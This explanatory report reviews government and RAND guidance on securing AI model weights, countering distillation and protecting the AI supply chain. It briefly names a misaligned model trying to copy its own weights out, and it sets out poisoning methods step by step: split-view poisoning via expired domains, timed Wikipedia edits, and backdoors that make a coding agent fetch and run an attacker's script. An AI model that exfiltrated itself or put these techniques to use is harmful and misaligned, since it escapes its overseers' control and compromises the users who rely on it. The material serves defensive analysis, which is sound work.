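RAND's report, based on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the attackers a system can withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop most professionals looking for an easy target. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of leading state hacking groups, and level 5 the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

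The table compares the guidance with these levels. The matches are approximate, because RAND describes its measures differently.

| Control in the NSA guidance | Direct theft | Extraction or distillation | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person control | Blocks a lone insider or one stolen account | No effect | 3 |
| Encryption, with keys held separately | Blocks theft of disks and backups | No effect | 2 |
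| Isolated storage | Blocks intruders from elsewhere in the network | No effect | 4 |
| Side-channel protection | Protects the encryption keys | Little effect | 4 for simple attacks, 5 for advanced ones |
| Minimal output | Little effect | Hinders extraction, slows distillation slightly | 3 |
| Monitoring of queries | Little effect | Main defence against both | 3 |

Two of the controls reach level 4, but the guidance as a whole does not. RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another, since a thief needs only one route. Level 4 also requires hardware limits on output, confidential computing and four independent layers of security, none of which the guidance includes. An organisation that followed all of its advice carefully might come near level 3.

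These measures would probably not stop a capable state that badly wanted the model. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice, which are mostly what the guidance recommends, could not defend an internet-connected system against such an attacker. It considered level 5 impossible at the time. Some of its experts disagreed. A few thought level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The agencies promise only that their steps can "significantly reduce the risks". That is fair, but the guidance is written for defence contractors and owners of National Security Systems, the organisations that states are most likely to target.

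Thiergart and colleagues have since drafted a standard for the top level. They wrote it for a non-profit task force, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their design keeps the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. The enclaves run only approved and signed code, and any transfer above the bandwidth limit must go on encrypted physical media.

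Level 5 security might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and the draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. Suitable hardware is also missing, because commercial AI chips aren't secured against physical attacks. In March 2026, level 5 was still a plan, which the task force hoped to make achievable by 2028 or 2029.

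Unlike the 2024 guidance, the draft also covers a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out, which it treats as a form of insider threat. It has no controls specific to this problem yet, but a limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a person or the model is sending the data.

Protecting model weights does not protect the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five security levels to research methods and design know-how, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Insights cannot be locked away like physical objects, since they can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

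### Distillation cases in 2025 and 2026

The thefts that American officials publicised most in 2026 were cases of distillation. In February, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported attacks on their models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce. A limit on each account, such as RAND recommends at level 3, would have missed much of this activity. Detecting the pattern requires comparing accounts with one another.

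In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American AI models. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described the perpetrators as breaking into American networks, but distillation requires only accounts, which may be fraudulent. Kratsios said that the copies are less capable than the originals, sell for less and can lack their safeguards. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he also argued that the copies' abilities may not last as detection improves. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

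The government planned to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International. Lawfare's commentators doubted that this would worry the Chinese laboratories.

NSA, CISA and the FBI published the most detailed official account in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and said that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly bought access through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where requests come from. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique but object to its scale, its targets and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

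They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. Some of the detail on DeepSeek is questionable, however. The advisory dates the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the distilled models. The dates may be approximate, but they make it harder to tell which models each DeepSeek model was distilled from.

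The three recommendations go well beyond the 2024 guidance. AI companies should look for suspicious patterns of use, such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage. They should compare their findings with those of other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, which would help them detect activity spread over thousands of accounts. They should also subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less valuable, though a company that wrongly flagged an honest customer would be giving a paying user worse answers without telling them.

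### Weights at the developer and weights in public

The 2024 guidance is for customers of the companies that train frontier models, but those companies own the most valuable weights. It refers developers to the 2023 guidelines, which offer less protection for weights. The weaker protection matters because developers have not always kept weights in one guarded place. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

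A model may be only as safe as its least protected copy, and customers hold some copies. RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer. Meta had given its model to outside researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Two-person control at that customer might have prevented the second leak.

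The controls would also work at a developer, since none of them depends on who trained the model. They would disrupt work more there, because researchers need to train, adjust and study the weights, whereas a deployer mostly runs them. The agencies have since addressed developers directly on distillation, in the September 2026 advisory. The most demanding advice for developers on theft of the weights themselves comes from RAND and the task force, neither of which is a government agency.

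The guidance is of little use for openly released weights. RAND excludes them from its report because guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download is pointless. The same problem affects the September advisory, which lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot AI distilled. OpenAI had itself published that model's weights, so account monitoring cannot detect someone who queries it on their own computer.

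A company that uses an open model may still have weights to protect. If it trains a downloaded model further on its customers' conversations, the resulting weights are not public, and they may reveal some of what the customers wrote. Encryption and isolated storage make sense for that version. The company also has to know that nobody has tampered with the model it downloaded, and keeping weights secret does not help with that.

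## Poisoned data and untrusted components in the supply-chain guidance

A company that builds on a downloaded model relies on outsiders who trained the model, collected its training data and wrote the software that loads it. The model, data and software, together with hardware and outside services, make up the *AI supply chain*. An attacker who corrupts one component can reach every company that uses it without breaking into any of them. The agencies have published guidance on securing the data, vetting suppliers and keeping an inventory of a system's components.

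### Who wrote the guidance

NSA's AI Security Center wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA, the FBI and the Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, and NSA (2025) announced it on 22 May. Canada's agency did not sign it. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, such as federal agencies and defence contractors, though some of the advice is useful only to people who collect data or train models.

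*Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* also covers models, software, hardware and services. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published it on 16 October 2025. The NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea co-signed a revised edition on 5 March 2026. The revision added advice to quarantine and test outside data before using it, according to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026).

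The inventory is the subject of *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) released on 12 May 2026. Italy's agency, ACN, and Germany's BSI led the work. CISA and the British, Canadian, French and Japanese agencies published it with them, in collaboration with the European Commission. France's agency, ANSSI, posted it a day later (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). Australia and New Zealand, which are not G7 members, did not sign it.

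### Poisoning a dataset through the web

The largest image datasets come from the web, and nobody can check every item in them. For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, their curators often publish an index instead of the images. The index lists a web address and a caption for each image, and users download the images themselves. Whoever owns a web address can change the content there while the index stays the same.

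Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. They called the attack *split-view poisoning*, because the curator and the later user see different content at the same address. It has four steps:

1. The attacker takes the public index and looks for domain names whose owners have let them expire.
2. The attacker buys some of these domains, choosing cheap ones that host many of the listed images.
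3. The attacker puts a new image at each listed address.
4. Anyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the new images with the old captions, and trains a model on them.

The attacker cannot change the captions, so must buy addresses whose captions suit the purpose. This is only a small obstacle, since in 2023 an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, for $60. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

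They then tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and training an image model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. In another test with 1,000 images, it made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90 per cent of the time.

Attackers need a different method to poison Wikipedia, because editors usually remove vandalism within minutes. Model developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes twice a month by copying articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, mostly to within half an hour. In *frontrunning poisoning*, the attacker edits the article just before that moment, so the edit stays in the snapshot even after an editor reverts it on the site. The researchers estimated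 that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles this way. Most of the other language editions they studied were more vulnerable.

The NSA and its partners repeat the $60 price and the 6.5 per cent figure in *AI Data Security*. They leave out the researchers' caveat that editing limits and IP address bans would probably keep an attacker well below 6.5 per cent.

It's unclear how often anyone has done this. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed both owner and images, and in the dataset they checked most closely they found one suspicious case, a domain owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. In a case study in the Australian guidance, the agencies write that attackers are already poisoning training data, and cite joint reporting on AI data security as confirmation. If they mean *AI Data Security*, they overstate what it shows, because in it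 the NSA and its partners call the attacks viable threats but describe no actual incident. The case study also cites research from 2025 in which several organisations had been victims. There is therefore little public evidence of real attacks, although the victims of a well-made attack might never notice it.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that a model has learned. The model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and then does what the attacker wants.

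*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of a model's training data, which is how researchers had previously measured the amount needed. Under that assumption, larger models are safer, because even 0.1 per cent of their training text is an enormous amount to plant. The research team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

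The team trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

Each poisoned document contained a normal passage, then the trigger, then random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team measured success by *perplexity*, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down.

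The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents, and the amount of clean text made almost no difference.

The same was true of fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely weakened the backdoor.

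The backdoor in these results produced gibberish, which is more a nuisance than a danger. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training would survive the later training that commercial models go through. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly faded as training continued on clean text.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested directly whether a more dangerous backdoor survives later training. They trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text that included some poisoned documents. They then put each model through three rounds of clean training to make it an AI agent that types commands on a computer. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical notes, and stated that a certain kind of file path calls for a command that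 downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, even after the model is in use.

The trigger was any file path containing the name of a particular company. Such paths could occur naturally on a victim's computer, so the attacker would not have to plant anything there. When 0.1 per cent of the training text was poisoned, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test requests. A success rate of about 8 per cent per attempt would be enough to produce that figure, but an agent that runs all day gives an attacker far more than 32 attempts.

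The attack also used a lot of poisoned text. At the 0.1 per cent rate, it came to 100 million tokens, well over 200 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The largest model still produced the command in some tests when the rate fell to 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the earlier study. Larger models were more vulnerable. At the 0.1 per cent rate, the smallest model produced the command for only 13.1 per cent of requests.

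### Code and backdoors in downloaded models

An attacker can also tamper with a finished model instead of its training data. To share a model, its developer *serialises* it, packing the weights and related components into a file. An attacker can take a popular model, add commands to the file and upload it to a model-sharing site. The 2023 guidelines described this danger for imported models.

The Australian guidance describes other places where an attacker can hide the code, including an installation script and the program that prepares data for the model. An attacker can also hide pieces of malware among the model's weights, where antivirus software may not look, and have them reassembled when the model runs. The model can still perform as well as before. According to the Australian agency, research from 2025 found that people were still uploading malicious model files to popular sharing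 platforms without setting off the security checks.

The simplest remedy is to use file formats that cannot hold executable code, or to set the software to load only the weights. The agencies note that these options rarely have significant downsides, which makes this some of the best advice in the document. Neither option protects against a backdoor in the weights.

To counter altered weights, the agencies suggest "refining" a model before use by removing some of its weights, compressing it or training it further. This can break up hidden malware, but it often makes the model perform somewhat worse. The agencies claim only that refining reduces some attacks. Their caution is justified, because the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived three rounds of further training.

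### What a matching hash proves

All the agencies recommend using cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to check that data and models are genuine. The earlier example of a shop with a customer-service chatbot illustrates the limits of these checks.

Suppose the shop wants to train its chatbot on last year's customer conversations. In 250 of them, an attacker posed as a customer and mentioned a false refund hotline number. On Monday, the shop's data team exports all the conversations to a file, computes the file's hash and signs the hash with a secret key. On Friday, the training team downloads the file, computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. The table shows the result for three versions of the file, with invented hashes.

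| File that the training team receives | Hash | Result of the check | Poisoned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's file, unchanged | 9f2c… | Passes | Yes |
| Monday's file, after an intruder changed another phone number on Wednesday | 41b7… | Fails | Yes |
| Monday's file, after a colleague deleted the 250 staged conversations without signing the new version | c80e… | Fails | No |

If an attacker altered the file before the data team signed it on Monday, the altered file passes verification and a clean version fails. A matching hash and a valid signature prove only that the file has not changed since it was signed. The Australian guidance warns that verification does not cover changes made before publication.

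A hash check stops split-view poisoning if the curator computed the hashes before the attacker bought the domain. The NSA and its partners therefore want curators to publish a hash for every item, and users to discard any item that doesn't match. But this can remove much of a dataset. When Carlini and colleagues revisited the 3.3 million images of one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, including any that a website had merely resized or saved in another format.

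Six of the datasets in the study have since adopted hashes, but a general web crawl has no trusted original to compare it with. The NSA and its partners acknowledge this and advise organisations that cannot vet such data properly not to use it for now.

*Provenance records* show where data came from, who changed it and when, which a hash does not. The NSA's guidance recommends keeping them in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, with each change signed by the person who made it. A ledger would not have stopped the attack on the shop by itself, but it would have shown that the conversations came through a public chat window, which is a good reason to inspect them before training. Once somebody noticed the false phone number, it would also have shown which models had trained on that batch.

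The remaining option is to trust the supplier. The agencies advise using reputable sources, and *AI Data Security* suggests that buyers obtain a formal certificate that a supplier's data and models are free from "known compromised data". The word "known" makes the certificate much weaker, because a supplier that had never checked for poisoned data could sign it truthfully.

### Filtering, dilution and testing

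The agencies also recommend checking the data itself for poisoning. For example, developers can filter out statistical outliers, or accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. These checks should catch clumsy attacks but would work less well against documents like those of Hu and colleagues, which read like normal technical writing and vary widely in topic and style.

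One recommendation in *AI Data Security* now looks doubtful. When there are only a few poisoned samples, the NSA and its partners advise adding more clean data to "outnumber" them, so that the model forgets them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues showed that this does little against a backdoor, even with hundreds of thousands of clean tokens for every poisoned one. The advice may still be sound for cruder poisoning that only makes a model less accurate.

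Tests of a model's performance can also miss a backdoor. As a rule of thumb, the NSA's guidance treats a slow decline in performance as a sign of *data drift*, the gradual ageing of a model's training data, and a sudden decline as a sign of an attack. But a backdoored model's performance doesn't decline until an input contains the trigger. After their initial training, the poisoned models in the 2026 study scored within a point of the clean ones on general ability.

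*AI Data Security* lists drift, which involves no attacker, as one of its three main risks, and it also covers biased and duplicated data. The Australian guidance has an entry on low-quality data, which it labels "not an intentional attack". Apart from attacks, then, both documents cover only models that perform badly because of bad data. Perfectly clean data would not have prevented the chatbot's false refund message, which came from what its developer had rewarded.

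### The G7 list of ingredients

The G7 agencies call an AI bill of materials an "SBOM for AI" and intend it to supplement the ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) that some software makers already provide. Their list has 50 fields in seven groups.

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| The bill itself | Author; version; data format name; data format version; author's signature; tool name; tool version; stage at which the author generated it; timestamp; dependency relationships |
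| The whole system | Name; components; producer; version; timestamp; data flow; data usage; input and output properties; intended application area |
| Models | Name; identifier; version; timestamp; producer; description; hash value; hash algorithm; properties; input and output properties; training properties; licence; external references |
| Datasets | Name; description; content; identifier; hash; provenance; statistical properties; sensitivity; dependency relationships; licence |
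| Infrastructure | Software; hardware |
| Security | Controls; compliance; policy information; references to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | Security metrics; operational performance |

Some fields hold a single value, such as a hash, but others would take pages to fill in properly. "Provenance", for example, includes the sources of a dataset, how the developer collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and how any synthetic data was generated. In many cases the author can link to other documentation.

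The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including a field for a system's level of autonomy in the bill of materials, but decided against it. The members agreed that autonomy matters for security because it affects how much damage a compromised system, particularly an AI agent, could do. They left the field out partly because some countries may address autonomy through safety requirements instead. A buyer could therefore read a complete bill of materials without learning whether the system can act on its own.

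### Arguments for and against bills of materials

Bills of materials help most when somebody discovers a bad component. If researchers found that a popular dataset was poisoned, a company with bills of materials could search them for the dataset's identifier and find the affected systems within minutes. Without them, it would have to ask every supplier and hope for accurate answers. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) add the economic argument that buyers who can see what is in a product can reward suppliers that choose their data and models carefully.

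However, the search works only at the level of whole datasets. A bill might list a web crawl of several hundred billion tokens with its date and hash, but readers couldn't tell from the entry whether the crawl contained 250 poisoned documents. The G7 agencies state that a bill of materials is not sufficient on its own and has to be connected to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

Friedman and Leiserson support bills of materials but criticise the G7 list. They argue that its "minimum elements" can hardly serve as a minimum when they are explicitly not mandatory. They also find some fields, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. The agencies drew up the list among themselves, whereas software makers, open-source developers and security researchers helped shape the earlier list for ordinary software. Their memo proposes starting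 with a smaller common core.

Disclosure may be the harder problem. Several fields cover information that a developer has good reasons to withhold, such as whether a dataset contains copyrighted or personal material and whether the developer crawled it from the web or paid for it. The model description should also name any models that the developer used for distillation, but a company that had distilled a competitor's model against its terms of use would be unlikely to disclose it. The G7 guidance allows "unknown" in place of a model file's hash if whoever prepares the bill of materials lacks access to the file.

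Even developers who publish their models document them poorly. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman ran an open-source generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The generator fills in a bill of materials for each model from the information it finds there. On average the bills scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 69. Only 39 per cent listed any datasets, and just 211 models had a description with real content.

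The tool that generated the bills may account for part of the shortfall. None of the bills listed compliance with a standard, for instance, which suggests the tool may have been unable to find that information. It is a less likely explanation for the low figure for datasets, since Hugging Face gives developers a place to name them.

The researchers made those bills themselves, and few developers seem to produce their own. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a paper on generating bills automatically during training, describes adoption as limited and attributes this to low awareness, immature tools and the manual work of keeping bills up to date. However, Friedman and Leiserson report that several companies sell AI bills of materials as a service, and that more than one large contractor claims to keep them internally, possibly in anticipation of government requirements.

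Those requirements have been slow to arrive. The EU's AI Act does not require a bill of materials, but it does require technical documentation with much of the same information, including details of training data and its origins. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts these obligations, which will be binding once in effect, with the voluntary G7 guidance.

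In July 2026, CISA and agencies from more than a dozen countries used *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (CISA, 2026) to update the general list of information that an SBOM should contain. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, the list also applies to AI software, and organisations should produce SBOMs and request them from suppliers. The list was not designed around models and datasets, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) notes that AI systems may need additional fields.

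The Australian supply-chain guidance goes furthest, advising organisations to "require and maintain" an AI bill of materials or equivalent documentation. A large customer could put this requirement in a contract today, but would first have to decide which of the 50 fields to include.

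## France's ANSSI and its cyber risk analysis of AI

ANSSI has published two documents that deal with what companies should let an AI system do and connect to. One is a technical guide for organisations that build or run generative AI, and the other is a short risk analysis for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. ANSSI is also unusually explicit about which AI questions it leaves to others.

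### The system that the 2024 guide assumes

ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024) contains 35 recommendations for organisations that use large language models. ANSSI published the French original on 29 April 2024 and dates the English translation to 27 September on its website. The guide mainly covers four uses: summarising documents, finding information in them, running chatbots, and writing program code.

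The model is only one part of the system ANSSI describes. In its example, a filter first checks the user's question for malicious requests. The system then searches a *vector database*, which stores the organisation's documents in a form that software can search by meaning, and adds the passages it finds to the question. The model writes an answer, and a second filter checks it for private or other sensitive information. Plugins may connect the system to other software, such as email. In the shop's chatbot, the refund function would be a plugin.

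An AI system goes through three phases: training, when developers make or adapt the model; deployment, when they integrate and test it; and production, when people use it. ANSSI sorts attacks into *infection* (corrupting the model or its data during training), *manipulation* (hijacking the running system with malicious queries) and *exfiltration* (stealing training data, users' data or model weights). It also adds traceability to the usual security properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability. To make a system traceable, organisations should log both the user's question and the final text sent to the model.

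### The strictest recommendations

Much of the guide is ordinary security practice, but a few of its recommendations would restrict what many companies do with AI.

ANSSI advises against letting an AI system carry out critical actions automatically, such as making bank transactions, publishing content, creating privileged user accounts, or doing anything with a physical effect on people. A person has to approve these actions, because most language models can answer the same question differently each time and sometimes *hallucinate*, or make things up. The shop's chatbot could prepare a refund, but an employee would have to release the money. This would be expensive for a shop with thousands of small refunds a day. ANSSI lets organisations decide which actions are critical, so the shop might reasonably let the chatbot pay small amounts by itself.

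When a system reads material that the organisation does not control, such as web pages or incoming emails, ANSSI separately advises limiting or even prohibiting any automatic action that the material can trigger, whether or not the action is critical. This is meant to guard against prompt injection, as in the sock order with an instruction hidden in the delivery notes. ANSSI and Germany's BSI took the restrictions on connected systems further in their 2025 zero trust principles.

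ANSSI recommends separate environments for training, deployment and production, each with its own network, storage, servers and accounts. Different people usually work in each phase, and the separation stops an attacker with a developer's stolen password from moving straight into the live system. ANSSI also advises against retraining a model in production, and against continuous learning, in which a model learns from users' messages as they arrive. Any customer could otherwise try to poison the model. Retraining should start again in the training environment, with data that somebody has selected and tested.

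The recommendations on training data are probably the most demanding. A model may repeat some of its training data nearly word for word, and it cannot apply access rights to that data as a database can. ANSSI therefore recommends training a model only on data that its users are entitled to see, which for services open to the public means publicly available data. The shop in the earlier example could not train its chatbot on old customer conversations as planned, but it could keep them in a database that checks each user's access rights.

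ANSSI also says staff should never enter sensitive data into public AI services that their organisation does not control, such as ChatGPT or the translation tool DeepL, because the organisation cannot verify what happens to the data.

The advice on AI-written code has aged less well. ANSSI wants organisations to prohibit such code from running automatically in the development environment, but a coding agent works by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. The French cybersecurity hub Campus Cyber published a guide to putting ANSSI's recommendations into practice, *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026), but it does not cover agents either.

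### The Paris risk analysis and its signatories

ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) has a wider audience, including executives and policymakers. Nineteen agencies from 18 countries co-signed it: Canada, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Singapore, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Two Dutch agencies signed, the country's cybersecurity centre and its intelligence service AIVD.

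No agency from the US, Australia or New Zealand signed, so the UK and Canada were the only Five Eyes countries to take part. ANSSI gave no reason for this in its announcement. Disagreement over the content seems unlikely to be the reason, because the paper builds on the 2023 guidelines, which CISA helped to lead.

The analysis starts with what an AI system depends on: computing capacity, models and their software libraries, and data. These may come from different suppliers, some much better at security than others. ANSSI then describes three kinds of attack that are specific to AI. Poisoning and extraction resemble the 2024 guide's infection and exfiltration. In *evasion*, an attacker alters an input so that the system misjudges it. ANSSI's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the press release that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a fraudster who, without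 altering the fraud detector, changes the details of a bank transfer until the detector lets it through.

The main part of the analysis is a list of five risk scenarios.

| Scenario | How it happens | ANSSI's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised hosting or management infrastructure | Attackers exploit common technical, organisational or human weaknesses | "Plausible and critical" |
| Supply-chain attack | Attackers exploit a weakness at a supplier or in a software library | Could jeopardise the entire AI system |
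| Spread to connected systems | Attackers use the AI system as a way in, for example by prompt injection | Particularly important if industrial systems are connected |
| Human and organisational failures | Staff rely too much on automation or use AI tools without approval | Long-term dependence is riskier in critical, highly automated activities |
| Malfunctioning responses | Attackers poison the training data | Takes significant effort, but can be particularly dangerous in health or physical security |

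The paper does not score the scenarios for likelihood or damage, but the press release says that ANSSI considers ordinary cyberattacks, such as hijacking an administrator's account, the most credible threat to AI systems. ANSSI considers attacks specific to AI less credible in the near future. In one example, an attacker poisons the model behind a warehouse's security cameras so that they ignore anyone wearing a certain colour, which ANSSI describes as particularly complex to carry out.

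Events over the next year did not contradict the ranking. ANSSI said in its February 2026 threat review, *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques*, that it knew of no poisoning incident. But the review also cites a finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model, which suggests that the attack may take less effort than ANSSI had assumed. The ranking is still good advice on what to fix first, since an organisation with badly protected administrator accounts has little reason to start with defences against poisoning.

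### What the paper asks for

ANSSI advises users, operators and developers to match an AI system's autonomy to the risk, with human approval where necessary. It also advises them to map their suppliers and datasets, keep only the connections the system needs, monitor it continuously, watch for new threats and rules, and train their staff, including executives.

An appendix turns this advice into questions and a checklist. Some items go beyond technical security, such as whether an organisation's suppliers are financially sound and whether it could get its data back from a provider in the time available.

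The paper recommends that policymakers support research on attacks and defences, support security testing and certification based on shared standards, promote good practice, and continue international work after the summit. It also recommends that cybersecurity agencies talk more to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, "while clearly defining respective perimeters and responsibilities".

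ANSSI held a crisis exercise on 11 February 2025 because, according to its *AI & Cyber* (2025), experts in AI and in cybersecurity were not cooperating enough. In the exercise, 200 professionals of 20 nationalities worked through two scenarios in which an attacker had compromised part of the AI supply chain.

The participants found that the opacity of AI systems can make vulnerabilities and malfunctions hard or even impossible to identify. They also wanted closer attention to how suppliers and customers share responsibility, especially when something goes wrong. In the exercise's discussions, which ANSSI published as an annex, participants noted that updating a model can disrupt the further training that customers have given it, so the usual fix of sending out a patch often doesn't work.

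### The questions that ANSSI leaves to others

The 2024 guide leaves out ethics, privacy, intellectual property, business secrecy and the protection of personal data. ANSSI accepts that these all matter in designing a model, but says they "do not fall within ANSSI's area of expertise".

The guide also excludes security issues related to data quality and model performance (including the accuracy, relevance and speed of a model's answers), apparently for a different reason. It deals only with the system's architecture, and its footnotes describe data quality and performance as business matters. ANSSI refers readers to other bodies, including BSI and NIST, for the excluded subjects.

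ANSSI describes itself as the national authority on cyber issues linked to AI, so it needs a way to decide which issues those are. Its short, undated note *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* defines the cybersecurity of an AI system by analogy with that of an ordinary system, to establish which weaknesses count as cybersecurity issues.

Other French bodies handle much of the rest. The data protection authority, CNIL, is responsible for personal data. The national metrology laboratory, LNE, tests how well AI systems perform and says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations (LNE, 2025). The Paris paper, *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (ANSSI, 2025), lists both as contributors, along with the computer science institute Inria, the defence ministry's AI agency AMIAD, and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation.

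Since 31 January 2025, France has also had a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, which brings together ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN. ANSSI's parent body, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, and the Directorate General for Enterprise lead it jointly. Its three missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of models, secure advanced models, and support regulation. INESIA therefore covers subjects both within and outside ANSSI's scope, though CNIL is not a member.

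### When a fault is both a performance and a security problem

A security agency has good reasons to keep to what it knows. ANSSI can speak with authority on whether a server is isolated or a file has been altered, but it has no special knowledge of what makes an AI system fair. Engineers can also follow its security advice without first deciding what counts as fair. CNIL enforces data protection law, so separate privacy rules from ANSSI could confuse organisations that already answer to CNIL.

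The case for excluding performance is weaker, as ANSSI's own warehouse example shows. If the cameras ignored people in green jackets, a thief wearing one could steal stock just as easily whether an attacker had poisoned the training data or the data had contained too few green jackets. The fifth scenario of the Paris paper covers the poisoning, but the 2024 guide excludes the shortage of green jackets because it is a data quality problem.

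The warehouse probably won't know at first which explanation is right. ANSSI warns that the root cause of an AI system's error is particularly difficult to find, but it doesn't say in either of its two documents who should take charge while the cause is unknown. The security team might find no sign of an intruder and close the case, while the data team might treat the theft as an accuracy problem and retrain the model without keeping the old data as evidence. INESIA could help with research and testing, but its stated missions don't include investigating an incident at one company.

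Attackers can also exploit errors that a model makes without their interference. Models that write code sometimes invent the names of software packages that don't exist. In *slopsquatting*, which ANSSI describes in its 2026 threat review, attackers publish malicious packages under those names and wait for someone to install them. Developers who treat the invented names as a minor quality problem will miss this security risk.

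In practice, ANSSI does not strictly exclude performance problems from its guidance. It bans automatic critical actions mainly because AI answers can be unreliable, which is a performance problem. It also recommends testing the quality of a system's answers before deployment and having a way to work without AI if the system fails. These measures help even when the cause of a problem is unknown. For example, the warehouse could put guards back on patrol while it investigated the cameras.

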